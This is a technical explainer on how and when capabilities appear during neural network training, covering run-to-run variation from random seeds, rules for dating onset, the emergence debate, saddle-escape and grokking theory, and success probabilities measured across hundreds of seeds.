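# When capabilities appear in training: variation between runs, and forecasting the timing as a distribution

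## What it means for a capability to appear during training

A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights, and gains its abilities through training. A program feeds it a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A language model learns in this way to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its average error falls fairly smoothly, but its performance on a single task, such as adding three-digit numbers or completing a phrase that occurred earlier in a text, often stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. If researchers train the same network twice on the same data and change only the random numbers, an ability can appear early in one run and late in the other, or in only one of them. A forecast of when a capability will appear therefore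 has to cover a range of possible times, and its author has to define beforehand what counts as appearing.

### Runs, recipes, seeds and checkpoints

A training run is the process of training a model once, from its starting weights to its last step. The seed is a number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so fixes the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. The recipe is everything else about the run, including the architecture, model size, data, batch size and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some step.

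van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, varied the seed and nothing else. They took five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly published language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (another word for weights), and trained each size nine more times with the original settings, code and data. A new seed did more than reshuffle. The software shuffles documents before it packs them into training sequences, so two runs read the same documents cut up differently. Each run left 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to the end at step 143,000. The cost of computing kept the project below half a billion parameters, and for the same reason most direct evidence on variation between runs comes from small models.

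Fixing the seed does not fully determine a training run. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a 12,000-parameter network, compared runs that shared a seed but used different numbers of processor threads. The difference in threads changed whether a run succeeded in 45 to 62 of 300 comparisons, depending on the threshold for success, while the overall share of successful runs stayed flat. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the starting weights one seed produces at two model sizes have no meaningful relation, so using the same seed does not reproduce the same run at a larger size.

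### Model scale and training time

People use the word "emergence" to describe two kinds of chart. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots performance against model scale, and each point is a separate, finished model. In that paper, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

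The alternative is to follow one run step by step, with training time on the axis. This is how grokking is observed, where a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all the division problems in a form of arithmetic with 97 numbers. The network got almost all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on problems it had not seen.

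Language models go through a transition early in training, when induction heads form. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that these heads form in a short window of training, which did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings.

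Four invented runs of 100,000 steps each show why a spread on one axis is a poor guide to the spread on the other.

| Run | Model | Seed | Step at which the ability appears | Accuracy at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 1 | 40,000 | 90% |
| B | small | 2 | not by 100,000 | 3% |
| C | large | 1 | 20,000 | 95% |
| D | large | 2 | 60,000 | 95% |

Runs C and D finish with the same score, so a chart of finished models shows no variation at the large size, even though the capability appeared 40,000 steps apart in the two runs. Runs A and B finish 87 points apart, and the table doesn't show whether B would have caught up at step 110,000 or never. A laboratory that had trained only B and C would report a large jump with scale, while one that had trained only A and C would report a gain of five points.

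Some studies need to consider both training time and model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay between reaching 99% accuracy on the training data and 98% on unseen data, for ten seeds at each model size. It then looks for the smallest size at which every seed shows a delay.

### Dating the onset on a single curve

The onset time is the step, token count or amount of compute at which a run first meets the event criterion, the measurable rule that decides when a capability counts as present. Here is an invented run with an evaluation every 10,000 steps:

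| Step (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 36 | 53 | 46 | 56 | 60 | 60 |

An absolute threshold of 50% puts the onset at step 60,000. If the threshold is instead half the run's maximum, or 30%, the run passes it by step 50,000. If the onset is the first bend, where the flat curve starts to rise, it falls at step 30,000. If the rule requires two consecutive evaluations at 50% or more, the first crossing doesn't count because of the dip at step 70,000, and the onset moves to step 80,000. The choice of rule shifts the onset by up to 50,000 steps, more than the gap between runs C and D above.

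Absolute thresholds suit grokking, where accuracy ends near 100%. Power and colleagues used a threshold of 99% accuracy on unseen problems, but the exact level is a convention. When *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* raised its threshold from 70% to 80% accuracy, the share of successful runs at the most favourable setting of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) fell from 90% to 70%, though the overall pattern across settings stayed the same.

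The relative rule came from research on children, which treats a word as learned at the age when half of them produce it. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapted this into a cut-off halfway between chance and a model's best score on a word. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) applied it to smoothed curves for single tokens. The rule has two drawbacks for forecasting. Nobody knows a run's maximum until the run is over, and a run that never gets past 6% accuracy is still given an onset, placed where accuracy reaches about 3% if chance is zero.

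The definition of onset can also change a study's conclusion. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families. When they used fixed thresholds, the tasks appeared in much the same order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. The order was no longer consistent when they defined onset relative to each model's best performance.

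Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, score how strongly a head attends to the right earlier token. They fit connected straight lines to this score over training and define the onset as the first bend. This marks the start of the score's rise; in the sample run they plot, accuracy at completing the repeated pattern rises slightly later. The method also requires early checkpoints. The openly published OLMo models have none between the start of training and 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably already formed.

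Requiring several good evaluations in a row helps avoid mistaking a temporary rise in a score for the appearance of a capability. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly without settling. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) requires 50% at three consecutive checkpoints. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) found that some of their measures fluctuated too much for any threshold, so they dated the learning of a word to the point where its curve stabilizes.

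The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely any rule can date a capability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) puts the onset midway between the first Pythia checkpoint at which the correct answer is the model's top choice and the checkpoint before it. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the recorded onset can be off by up to 500 steps. Chang and colleagues increase the gap from 100 steps at the start of a run to 25,000 at the end, so they can date early abilities far more precisely than late ones.

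### The emergence debate of 2022 and 2023

Wei and colleagues held that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) countered that the sudden jumps in performance came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. In their argument, the probability p that a model gets a single token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters N, for instance as p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L, which rises later and more steeply for longer answers. For a five-token answer, increasing p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%.

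"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3 models doing arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability result from how performance is measured. Scoring answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of requiring a perfect answer, turned the jumps into gradual improvements. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

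Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that the models' loss, a continuous measure of error, improved at sizes where accuracy was still at chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. They found that LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how much probability the model put on the right option.

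The remaining disagreement is over which metric matters. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the situation to an athlete whose jumping height improves steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. It argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle, because a chain of reasoning fails if one step fails, and often nobody can break the task into predictable parts before some model has solved it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer metric should still count as emergent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. Zhao and colleagues have since complicated both positions with evidence that finished runs can cluster into successes and failures even under a continuous metric.

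The formula p^L applies over training time as well. If p climbs steadily during a run, the ability will seem to arrive late and suddenly under a criterion that requires perfect long answers, and earlier under one that gives partial credit. A forecaster can use either criterion, provided it stays fixed and matches the intended use of the ability.

### Terms for a spread of onset times

Suppose ten runs share a recipe, each with its own seed and each 100,000 steps long. Eight acquire an ability, at steps 20,000, 24,000, 30,000, 34,000, 40,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 70,000. Two do not. The success probability, the share of seeds that acquire the ability by the end of training, is 80% in this sample. The other terms are:

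| Term | Meaning | In the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The possible onset times together with their probabilities | 20% of the onsets fall at or before step 24,000 |
| Quantile | The time by which a given share of runs has acquired the ability | The 50% quantile, or median, is 40,000 |
| Coefficient of variation | The standard deviation divided by the mean | About 40% among the eight successful runs |
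| Right-censored run | A run that ended before the capability appeared, so that its onset time is known only to exceed its length | Two runs, each with an onset beyond 100,000 |
| Survival curve | The share of runs still without the ability, step by step | 40% after step 40,000 and 30% after step 50,000 |
| Hazard | The share of the runs still without the ability that acquire it in the next interval | One in four, or 25%, between steps 40,000 and 50,000 |

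*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports nine grokking runs at one weight decay setting. The mean onset was 3,398 steps and the standard deviation was 361 steps, a coefficient of variation of about 11%.

Censoring is easy to mishandle. The eight successful runs have a mean onset of 38,500 steps, but that figure leaves out the two slowest runs. Entering those two at 100,000 raises the mean to 50,800, which is still only a lower bound. Liu and colleagues entered tasks that had not appeared within one trillion tokens at 1,001 billion, which is harmless for a ranking but would bias an average downwards. Censoring does not affect the median as long as more than half of the runs succeed.

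Whether a capability appears can depend on how long the training run lasts. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) stopped training its networks at 150,000 steps, and for one recipe near the edge of the region where grokking occurs, chance could determine whether a network generalised by then.

Survival and hazard describe the same data in different ways. At step 40,000, 40% of the runs still lack the ability, which is the survival figure. A quarter of those runs acquire it in the next 10,000 steps, which is the hazard, and survival drops to 30%. The hazard is the figure to use partway through a run, when the ability has not yet appeared, to estimate the chance that it will appear in the next stretch. In the ten runs, the hazard falls to zero after step 70,000, but only two runs still lack the ability by then, too few to show whether such seeds will never learn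 it or just need more time.

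## Why identical recipes can reach the same ability at different times

Theories of training describe one mechanism that makes some runs acquire an ability late and another that prevents some runs from ever acquiring it. The simpler mechanism causes only delay. Every run follows the same course, but some start with a weaker version of the feature they need.

### Exponential growth from a random start

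Suppose an ability depends on one feature inside a network, and the signal for that feature passes through two weights in successive layers. Training changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. While one weight is tiny, changing the other does very little, so both grow slowly at first and faster as they get larger. If they are equal, each grows in proportion to its current size u:

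u(t) = u₀ · exp(λt)

Here u₀ is the size at the start, t is the number of steps and λ is the growth rate. The ability appears when u reaches a threshold θ, so the onset time is

T = (1/λ) · ln(θ/u₀)

The recipe determines λ and θ, while the seed determines u₀. For an example, let u₀ = σ|Z|, where σ is the scale of the starting weights and Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). With λ = 0.01 per step and θ = 1, the onset times are:

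| Starting scale σ | Mean onset (steps) | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 754 | 111 | 623 to 968 | 15% |
| 0.000001 | 1,445 | 111 | 1,314 to 1,658 | 8% |

Making the starting weights a thousand times smaller delays every run by the same 691 steps. The standard deviation stays at about 1.11/λ, because only the term −ln|Z|/λ differs between seeds, so the spread relative to the mean roughly halves. Halving λ doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, which leaves the relative spread unchanged.

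The late tail is longer than the early one. At σ = 0.001, the median is 730 steps. The fastest 1% of runs acquire the ability before step 596, and the slowest 1% take more than 1,129 steps. Late in training the hazard levels off at λ, so about 1% of the remaining runs acquire the ability at each step. Every run eventually acquires it, though 3.6% still lack it at step 1,000 and 0.5% at step 1,200.

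### Escape from a saddle point

This picture comes from research on gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the error. A saddle point is a level point on that surface where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. For example, the surface x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0). With a step size of 1/4, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. A run that starts at y = 0.001 passes y = 1 after 18 steps, and one that starts at y = 0.00001 takes 29.

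*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) uses this surface to show that escape can take a very long time from a start in an extremely thin band around y = 0. Nobody would choose such a start in practice, so the paper also constructs a surface with a long slope that funnels a large region of starting points into the band. *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2020) shows that escape can be fast if the starting point has a large enough component along the escape direction.

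A network with very small weights starts near a saddle, because the loss surface is level where all the weights are zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. As the starting scale α shrinks, the time to leave the saddle grows like −log α with two layers and like α^−(L−2) with L > 2 layers. They also proved that, in the limit of tiny starting weights, every random start follows the same path away from the saddle, apart from its timing and a rotation of the hidden layers that doesn't affect the output. This holds with probability 1 for up to three layers. For deeper networks they proved only a probability of at least one half, because they couldn't rule out that a run gets stuck, but they conjecture that it always escapes.

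Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended these laws to networks with smooth nonlinear layers. They found that the delay depends on r, the number of layers that start with small weights, and not on the total number of layers. In their simplest case, r equal weights of starting size ε carry the signal. The push on each weight is multiplied by all the others, so a weight of size w grows at the rate λw^(r−1). The rate λ is the product of two quantities: how strongly the inputs correlate with the target, and how strongly the remaining layers pass on the signal. With two small layers, this is the exponential growth derived above. Putting the same numbers into the formulas (λ = 0.01, θ = 1 and ε = 0.001|Z|) shows how strongly r affects the spread:

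| Small layers | Time to threshold | Median onset (steps) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (θ − ε)/λ | 100 | less than one step apart |
| 2 | ln(θ/ε)/λ | 730 | 623 to 968 |
| 3 | (1/ε − 1/θ)/λ | 148,000 | 51,000 to 1,590,000 |

The spread in the last row is far larger than it would be in a real network, because a real layer has many weights and their combined strength varies much less than a single random number. Still, the table suggests that how much the seed matters depends on the network's design.

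To test the theory, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r from one to six, using the smallest starting scale, and then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the median escape times of 12 random starts. This confirms how the typical delay depends on the starting scale, but it gives little information about the shape of the distribution across seeds. The theorem also assumes that the untrained network's output is already positively correlated with the target, which is not true of every seed.

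A higher input dimension can also lengthen the wait, because a random direction overlaps less with any particular direction when there are more dimensions. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), the overlaps between the network's units and the features they have to learn start at random values of order 1/√N, where N is the input dimension, and then grow exponentially. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) describes two neurons that first move to the same point and then have to separate. The time they take to separate depends on the logarithm of their small initial difference. For ordinary random starting weights, the formula suggests that this time grows with half the logarithm of the input dimension.

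### What the simple model leaves out

The worked example is only an illustration. It leaves out training noise and competing solutions, and it assumes that the ability needs exactly one feature, which can form in exactly one place.

Real training estimates each step from a small batch of data, which adds noise. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found that extra noise kept runs on a plateau longer on a small task. Escape was 3.6 times slower when the extra noise came from the learning rate, and it took 1.8 times as many tokens when the noise came from the batch size. A two-layer linear network never left the plateau on this task, so the linear theory does not cover every plateau.

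If an ability needs several features, it appears only when the slowest one has formed. With ten independent features, each following the worked example at σ = 0.001, the median onset rises from 730 to about 938 steps. If one feature is enough and it can form in any of ten places, the ability appears as soon as the feature forms in one of them. The median onset falls from 730 to about 630 steps, and the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles narrows from 345 steps to about 91.

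This kind of redundancy may be one reason wider networks vary less. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer linear networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 units per layer, using ten seeds for each width. The differences between seeds shrank as the width grew, even in the setting where wider networks stayed on their plateaus longer.

### Solvable models of grokking

In models of grokking, a network can fit its training data but at first fail on new data. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved two such models and derived the full probability distribution of the grokking time, which is the delay between the training error reaching zero and the test error reaching zero. This delay excludes the training time before the network fits its training data.

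Their one-dimensional model sorts numbers into positive and negative with a single cut-off. A gap of width 2ε, centred on zero, separates the two classes. Training moves the cut-off towards a resting point that depends on the average x̄ of the training numbers. If the resting point lies inside the gap, the model eventually makes no errors on new numbers. Otherwise it never gets there. With two training examples per class, the probability of success is

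1 − (1 + 2ε) · exp(−4ε)

when the model has no regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. This gives 64% for ε = 0.4 and 8% for ε = 0.04. The grokking time for a successful run is

ln(1 + m/(ε − x̄))

where m is the distance from the edge of the gap to the nearest positive training example. As x̄ approaches ε, the time grows without limit, so the slowest successes come from training sets that almost led to failure.

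The starting cut-off does not affect this time, as long as it lies beyond the nearest positive example. Two runs on the same training examples therefore grok after the same delay. In this model, the seed matters only if it also determines the training examples, as it does when it is used to split the data into training and test sets.

In the other model, when a run groks depends on its starting weights. The two classes fill two balls in D-dimensional space, shifted in opposite directions, and the model separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. The weight along the line between the balls settles quickly, while the other weights decay slowly. If those other weights start small enough, the run groks during the fast phase, after a delay that depends on its starting weights. All other runs grok during the slow phase, all with the same delay in the approximate solution. The distribution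 of delays is therefore bimodal, and runs in both clusters succeed. With five dimensions and a shift of 2, the formula puts about 5% of runs in the fast cluster.

Žunkovič and Ilievski compared this prediction with a small network trained on rule 30, which updates each cell in a row from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They kept most of the network fixed and trained only its last part, from many random starts. In most cases the grokking times formed two clusters, as predicted. But stronger regularisation often lengthened the delay, whereas in the model it shortens the slow phase. The comparison therefore supports the general shape of the distribution, as they had expected, but not its numbers.

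Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, derived a formula for a linear model that learns to copy another linear model. The delay depends mainly on the ratio a = d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples:

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √a)) / (2η(1 − √a)²)

With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the delay is about 720 steps for a = 0.5, 56,000 for a = 0.9 and 287,000 for a = 0.95. The delay becomes infinite as a approaches 1. When a is above 1, the examples cannot determine all the weights, and training never changes the undetermined part, so the model never generalises perfectly. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely matched the predicted curves without any fitted constants.

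The calculation assumes a very large model and dataset, where random differences average out, so it gives a single delay with no spread. In the exact equations for a finite model, most of the test error remaining late in training lies along the direction in which the training data vary least. The time to reduce this error to a target level ℓ is roughly ln(c²/ℓ)/(4ην), where c is the starting error along that direction and ν is the variance of the data along it. The starting weights affect only the logarithm, while the choice of training data affects ν, which is close to zero when a is close to 1. Near that critical point, a different sample of data can therefore shift the timing far more than different starting weights can.

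In this model, accuracy rises suddenly because the score is all-or-nothing, while the error falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar argument about emergent abilities. Levi and colleagues conclude that a late jump in accuracy need not mean that a model has moved from memorising to understanding.

### Why longer contexts slow induction heads

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculated how long an induction head takes to form. Their task presents N items, each followed by a label, then repeats one item and asks for its label. Their model is a simplified version, with two attention layers, of the transformer architecture behind most language models. Three quantities account for almost all of the induction head's formation. α controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, β how strongly the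 repeated item attends to the matching label, and γ how strongly the model copies that label to its output.

γ grows first. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, and the correct label makes up a share of this average proportional to 1/N. Copying the average is slightly better than giving no answer, so γ reaches its threshold after a time proportional to N. β is slower, because the untrained first layer also passes on only a weak trace of which item came before each label. The two weak signals multiply, which makes the push on β proportional to 1/N² and its time proportional to N². Once β and γ are in place, α follows quickly. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

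In the theory, the seed has no effect because all weights start at zero and every step uses the average over all possible data. To test the predicted timing, Muşat and colleagues trained only the three quantities and lowered the threshold for α and β from 0.5 to 0.1. The times followed the predicted square law, but this tests the reduced model and not a full transformer.

Evidence from more realistic training only partly fits. Aoyama and colleagues used a power law to predict when induction heads form in language models. The law includes both context length and batch size, but batch size has no role in a theory that averages over all data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, small models predicted patterns of cells that update by fixed rules. Longer sequences sometimes shortened the initial plateau, because they gave the model more useful information.

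The theories differ on what varies between runs, and so on the shape of the distribution:

| Theory | Source of variation | Predicted distribution | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential escape | Starting strength of the feature | One peak with a long late tail, and no failures | Typical time against starting scale |
| One-dimensional grokking | Training examples | A late tail that merges into failure | Not tested on a network |
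| Two-ball grokking | Starting weights | Two clusters of successful runs | Shape only, on rule 30 |
| Linear estimators | None in very large models | A single time | Error and accuracy curves, and the delay |
| Induction heads | None | A single time | Growth with N², in the reduced model |

### Delay and competition

A run can also fail to learn the useful feature because it learns another solution first. Training responds only to the remaining error, so if a shortcut or a set of memorised answers removes nearly all of it, little is left to drive the feature's growth.

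Suppose the worked example also includes a shortcut that starts at its own random strength and grows by the same law, and whichever reaches the threshold first permanently stops the other. If both grow at the same rate, the useful feature reaches the threshold first in half of the seeds. If the shortcut grows 10% faster, the feature is first in about 29%. If the starting weights are also a thousand times smaller, this drops to about 16%, because both take longer to reach the threshold and the difference in growth rate has more effect. The success probability then depends on both the recipe and the seed, and a longer run does not change it.

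Delay and competition can look the same at the end of a short run. If delay is the only cause, the share of runs without the ability keeps falling towards zero, whereas with competition it levels off above zero because the remaining runs stop acquiring the ability. Telling the two apart requires training the unsuccessful runs for much longer than a typical successful run takes.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) shows how difficult it can be to tell a delayed run from one that will never learn. In all 15 of its grokking runs, the network passed an early turning point within 60 steps, with almost no difference between seeds, and then stayed on a plateau. The plateau was longer with weaker weight decay. Runs escaped after about 8,900 steps on average at a weight decay of 1.0, and after about 147,000 at 0.1. Without weight decay, none of the three seeds escaped within 50,000 steps, and test accuracy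 stayed near 1%. The paper concludes that escape requires weight decay, but 50,000 steps is only about a third of the average wait at a weight decay of 0.1, so these runs may only have been delayed. Measurements inside the network support the conclusion better. Without weight decay, the scatter among examples of the same class grew enormously, when it should shrink as a network learns to group them.

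When solutions compete, a shortcut that leaves some error uncorrected can also delay the better solution for thousands of steps without preventing it. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), models first learned a shortcut and later switched to a circuit that copies the answer from the context. Where the switch happened, it was abrupt, with the measure of copying rising from near chance to above 0.95 between two evaluations. Its timing depended on the training documents as well as the seed. At the lowest value of one document statistic, the average switch came at step 4,220, 5,500 or 6,100, depending on the seed. At the highest value, both seeds tested had switched by step 400.

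## Small tasks trained from hundreds of seeds

If chance decides which solution a run settles on, the share of seeds that succeed is a property of the training recipe, and measuring it takes many runs. When the success probability is 50%, ten runs can easily produce anywhere from two to eight successes. The share observed in 200 runs will usually be within seven percentage points of the true one.

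In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks, with 200 seeds per model size on addition and 250 on counting. In the addition task, the model adds two long numbers and writes the answer from the last digit backwards, so that it can work out each carry before it needs it. A marker beside each digit shows its place. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and lists every number from the first to the second.

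Both tests use longer sequences than the training data. The counting models are trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60, and the addition test uses length 40. A model can handle the longer sequences if it has learned the procedure, but fails if it has learned something tied to the training lengths. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

The models vary in width and depth. For addition, one series widens the model from one attention head to 12 while keeping six layers, and the other deepens it from one layer to 12 while keeping eight heads. Addition runs last up to 30,000 steps and counting runs up to 10,000.

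### Smooth and abrupt curves from the same recipes

A chart of performance against model size usually shows one run per size. Zhao and colleagues could draw hundreds of such charts by connecting results with the same seed number. A seed has no consistent meaning across sizes, so each chart effectively shows one randomly chosen run per size. Some of the curves rise steadily, while others stay near zero and then jump.

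They picked out the extremes using two scores from BIG-Bench. Both start with the difference between the best and worst results across sizes, made negative if the best result came at the smaller size. Linearity divides this difference by the root mean square of the changes in result between neighbouring sizes, and breakthroughness divides it by the root median square. A single large change raises the mean but hardly moves the median, so a curve with one jump scores low on linearity and high on breakthroughness.

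An invented example shows how one set of recipes can produce both kinds of curve. Failed runs score 2% at every size.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0% | 10% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of successful runs | none | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Average over all runs | 2% | 7% | 19% | 33% | 49% | 72% |
| Most common outcome | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 80% | 90% |
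| Seed A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Seed B | 2% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Seed A happened to fail at every size but the largest, so its curve looks like a textbook case of emergence. Seed B succeeded early, so after the first step its curve shows only the slow improvement of successful runs. The linearity score is 2.2 for seed A and 3.8 for seed B. Seed B's breakthroughness is 8.8, while seed A's has no upper limit because its median step is zero.

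If the draws at different sizes are independent, about half the seeds in this example succeed at some size and then fail at a larger one. A lab that trains only one run per size could easily conclude that scaling up had removed the ability.

### Gradual changes in a mixture of outcomes

The table also contains the explanation that Zhao and colleagues give for sudden jumps. At each size, the results form a mixture of two groups. If p is the success probability, m the average accuracy of successful runs and f that of failed runs, the average over all runs is

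p · m + (1 − p) · f

As the model grows, p and m both rise gradually. The most common outcome stays at the failure peak while that peak is the larger one, then jumps to the success peak. In the example, it goes from 2% to 80% between sizes 4 and 5, while the success probability rises by only 15 points.

This account partly supports both sides of the emergence debate. A single run can go from nearly useless to nearly perfect between one model size and the next, as Wei and colleagues reported. Schaeffer and colleagues were also right that a smooth quantity underlies the jump, but that quantity is the probability that a run succeeds, and rescoring one run's answers with a finer metric can't reveal it.

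The average score over seeds changes smoothly with size, but almost no individual run scores close to it. At size 5 the average is 49%, although every run scores either 2% or 80%. If a fraction p of runs get the high score m and the rest get the low score f, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) · (m − f), which is about 38 points here. An average of three runs at that size would have a standard error of 22 points, enough to hide most trends with scale or create false ones.

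The average can also fall as models get larger. Suppose a wider model raises the accuracy of successful runs from 80% to 90% but lowers the chance that a run succeeds from 60% to 50%. The average then drops from 49% to 46%. Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which widening the model lowered performance while deepening it helped, and they attribute dips in the average to failed runs. Anyone who reports only averages would mistake such a dip for a loss of ability in the typical model, when it comes from more runs failing.

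Depth and width may affect different parts of the mixture. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, reported that depth changed the likelihood of success, while width improved the average performance of successful models. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer makes this distinction, so it is safer to treat it as a finding about particular tasks and sizes than as a rule.

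### The smallest model that can succeed

The probability of success rises gradually with model size, but the second cluster of results appears abruptly at a threshold size. In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues place the threshold at two heads of width or three layers of depth. The results split from one cluster into two there, at sizes well below those at which most seeds succeed.

The researchers interpret the threshold as the minimum capacity for the task, meaning the size of the smallest model that can carry out the general procedure. On the counting task, for example, one-layer models reached nearly perfect accuracy on sequences of the training length, but all of them failed on longer ones, whatever their width. More seeds would probably not help such a model. Even so, 250 failures in 250 runs are compatible with a success probability of about 1%, so an observed threshold depends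 a little on how many seeds the researchers trained.

Enough capacity guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and just above the capacity threshold, training from a random start seldom reaches them. Suppose, for example, that each attention head has an independent 5% chance of starting close enough to a useful pattern, and that one such head is sufficient. With h heads, the probability of success is then 1 − 0.95^h, which is 10% for two heads and 34% for eight. It passes 50% only at 14 heads, even though a model with two could already represent the solution.

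Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this kind of search on a harder puzzle. A light bulb has n switches, of which only k matter, and flipping any one of those k turns the bulb on or off. The network sees random switch settings and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to learn which switches matter. This is difficult because knowing the settings of only some of the k switches gives no information about the bulb. With 50 switches and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible groups, and the data look like noise until the network finds the right one.

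They proved a limit on how likely any network is to find it. For at least one choice of relevant switches, the success probability is at most

2rT / (τ² · C)

where r is the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, C the number of possible groups and τ the error in each measured training signal. About 1/τ² examples are enough to reach that precision. Doubling the parameters, the steps or the data therefore doubles the ceiling on the success probability, and a shortage of one can be made up with another. The formula only sets an upper limit, so a network can do worse than it allows.

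Edelman and colleagues did about 200,000 training runs to see what ordinary training achieves, with widths from 10 to 100,000 units and datasets from 100 to a million examples. The main chart gives the share of successes in 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded more often at every dataset size, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. This is because some units happen to start with weights that let them find the relevant switches from less data, and a wider network contains more of these units.

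More data had a less consistent effect. In some narrower networks, the success probability fell and training took longer when the dataset grew, but this effect disappeared in wider networks. A success probability measured at one width and dataset size can therefore rise or fall when the amount of data changes. Width clearly raised the chance of success on the switch puzzle, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' workshop result, which is another reason not to generalise about width and depth from one task.

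### Multiple-choice questions and grammatical rules

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly published language models. They replaced the last layer with new random weights and then trained the model further. They did this with many different seeds for each of two model sizes, 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and for several mixtures of training data. The mixtures combined ordinary news text with questions from MMLU, a large test of four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects.

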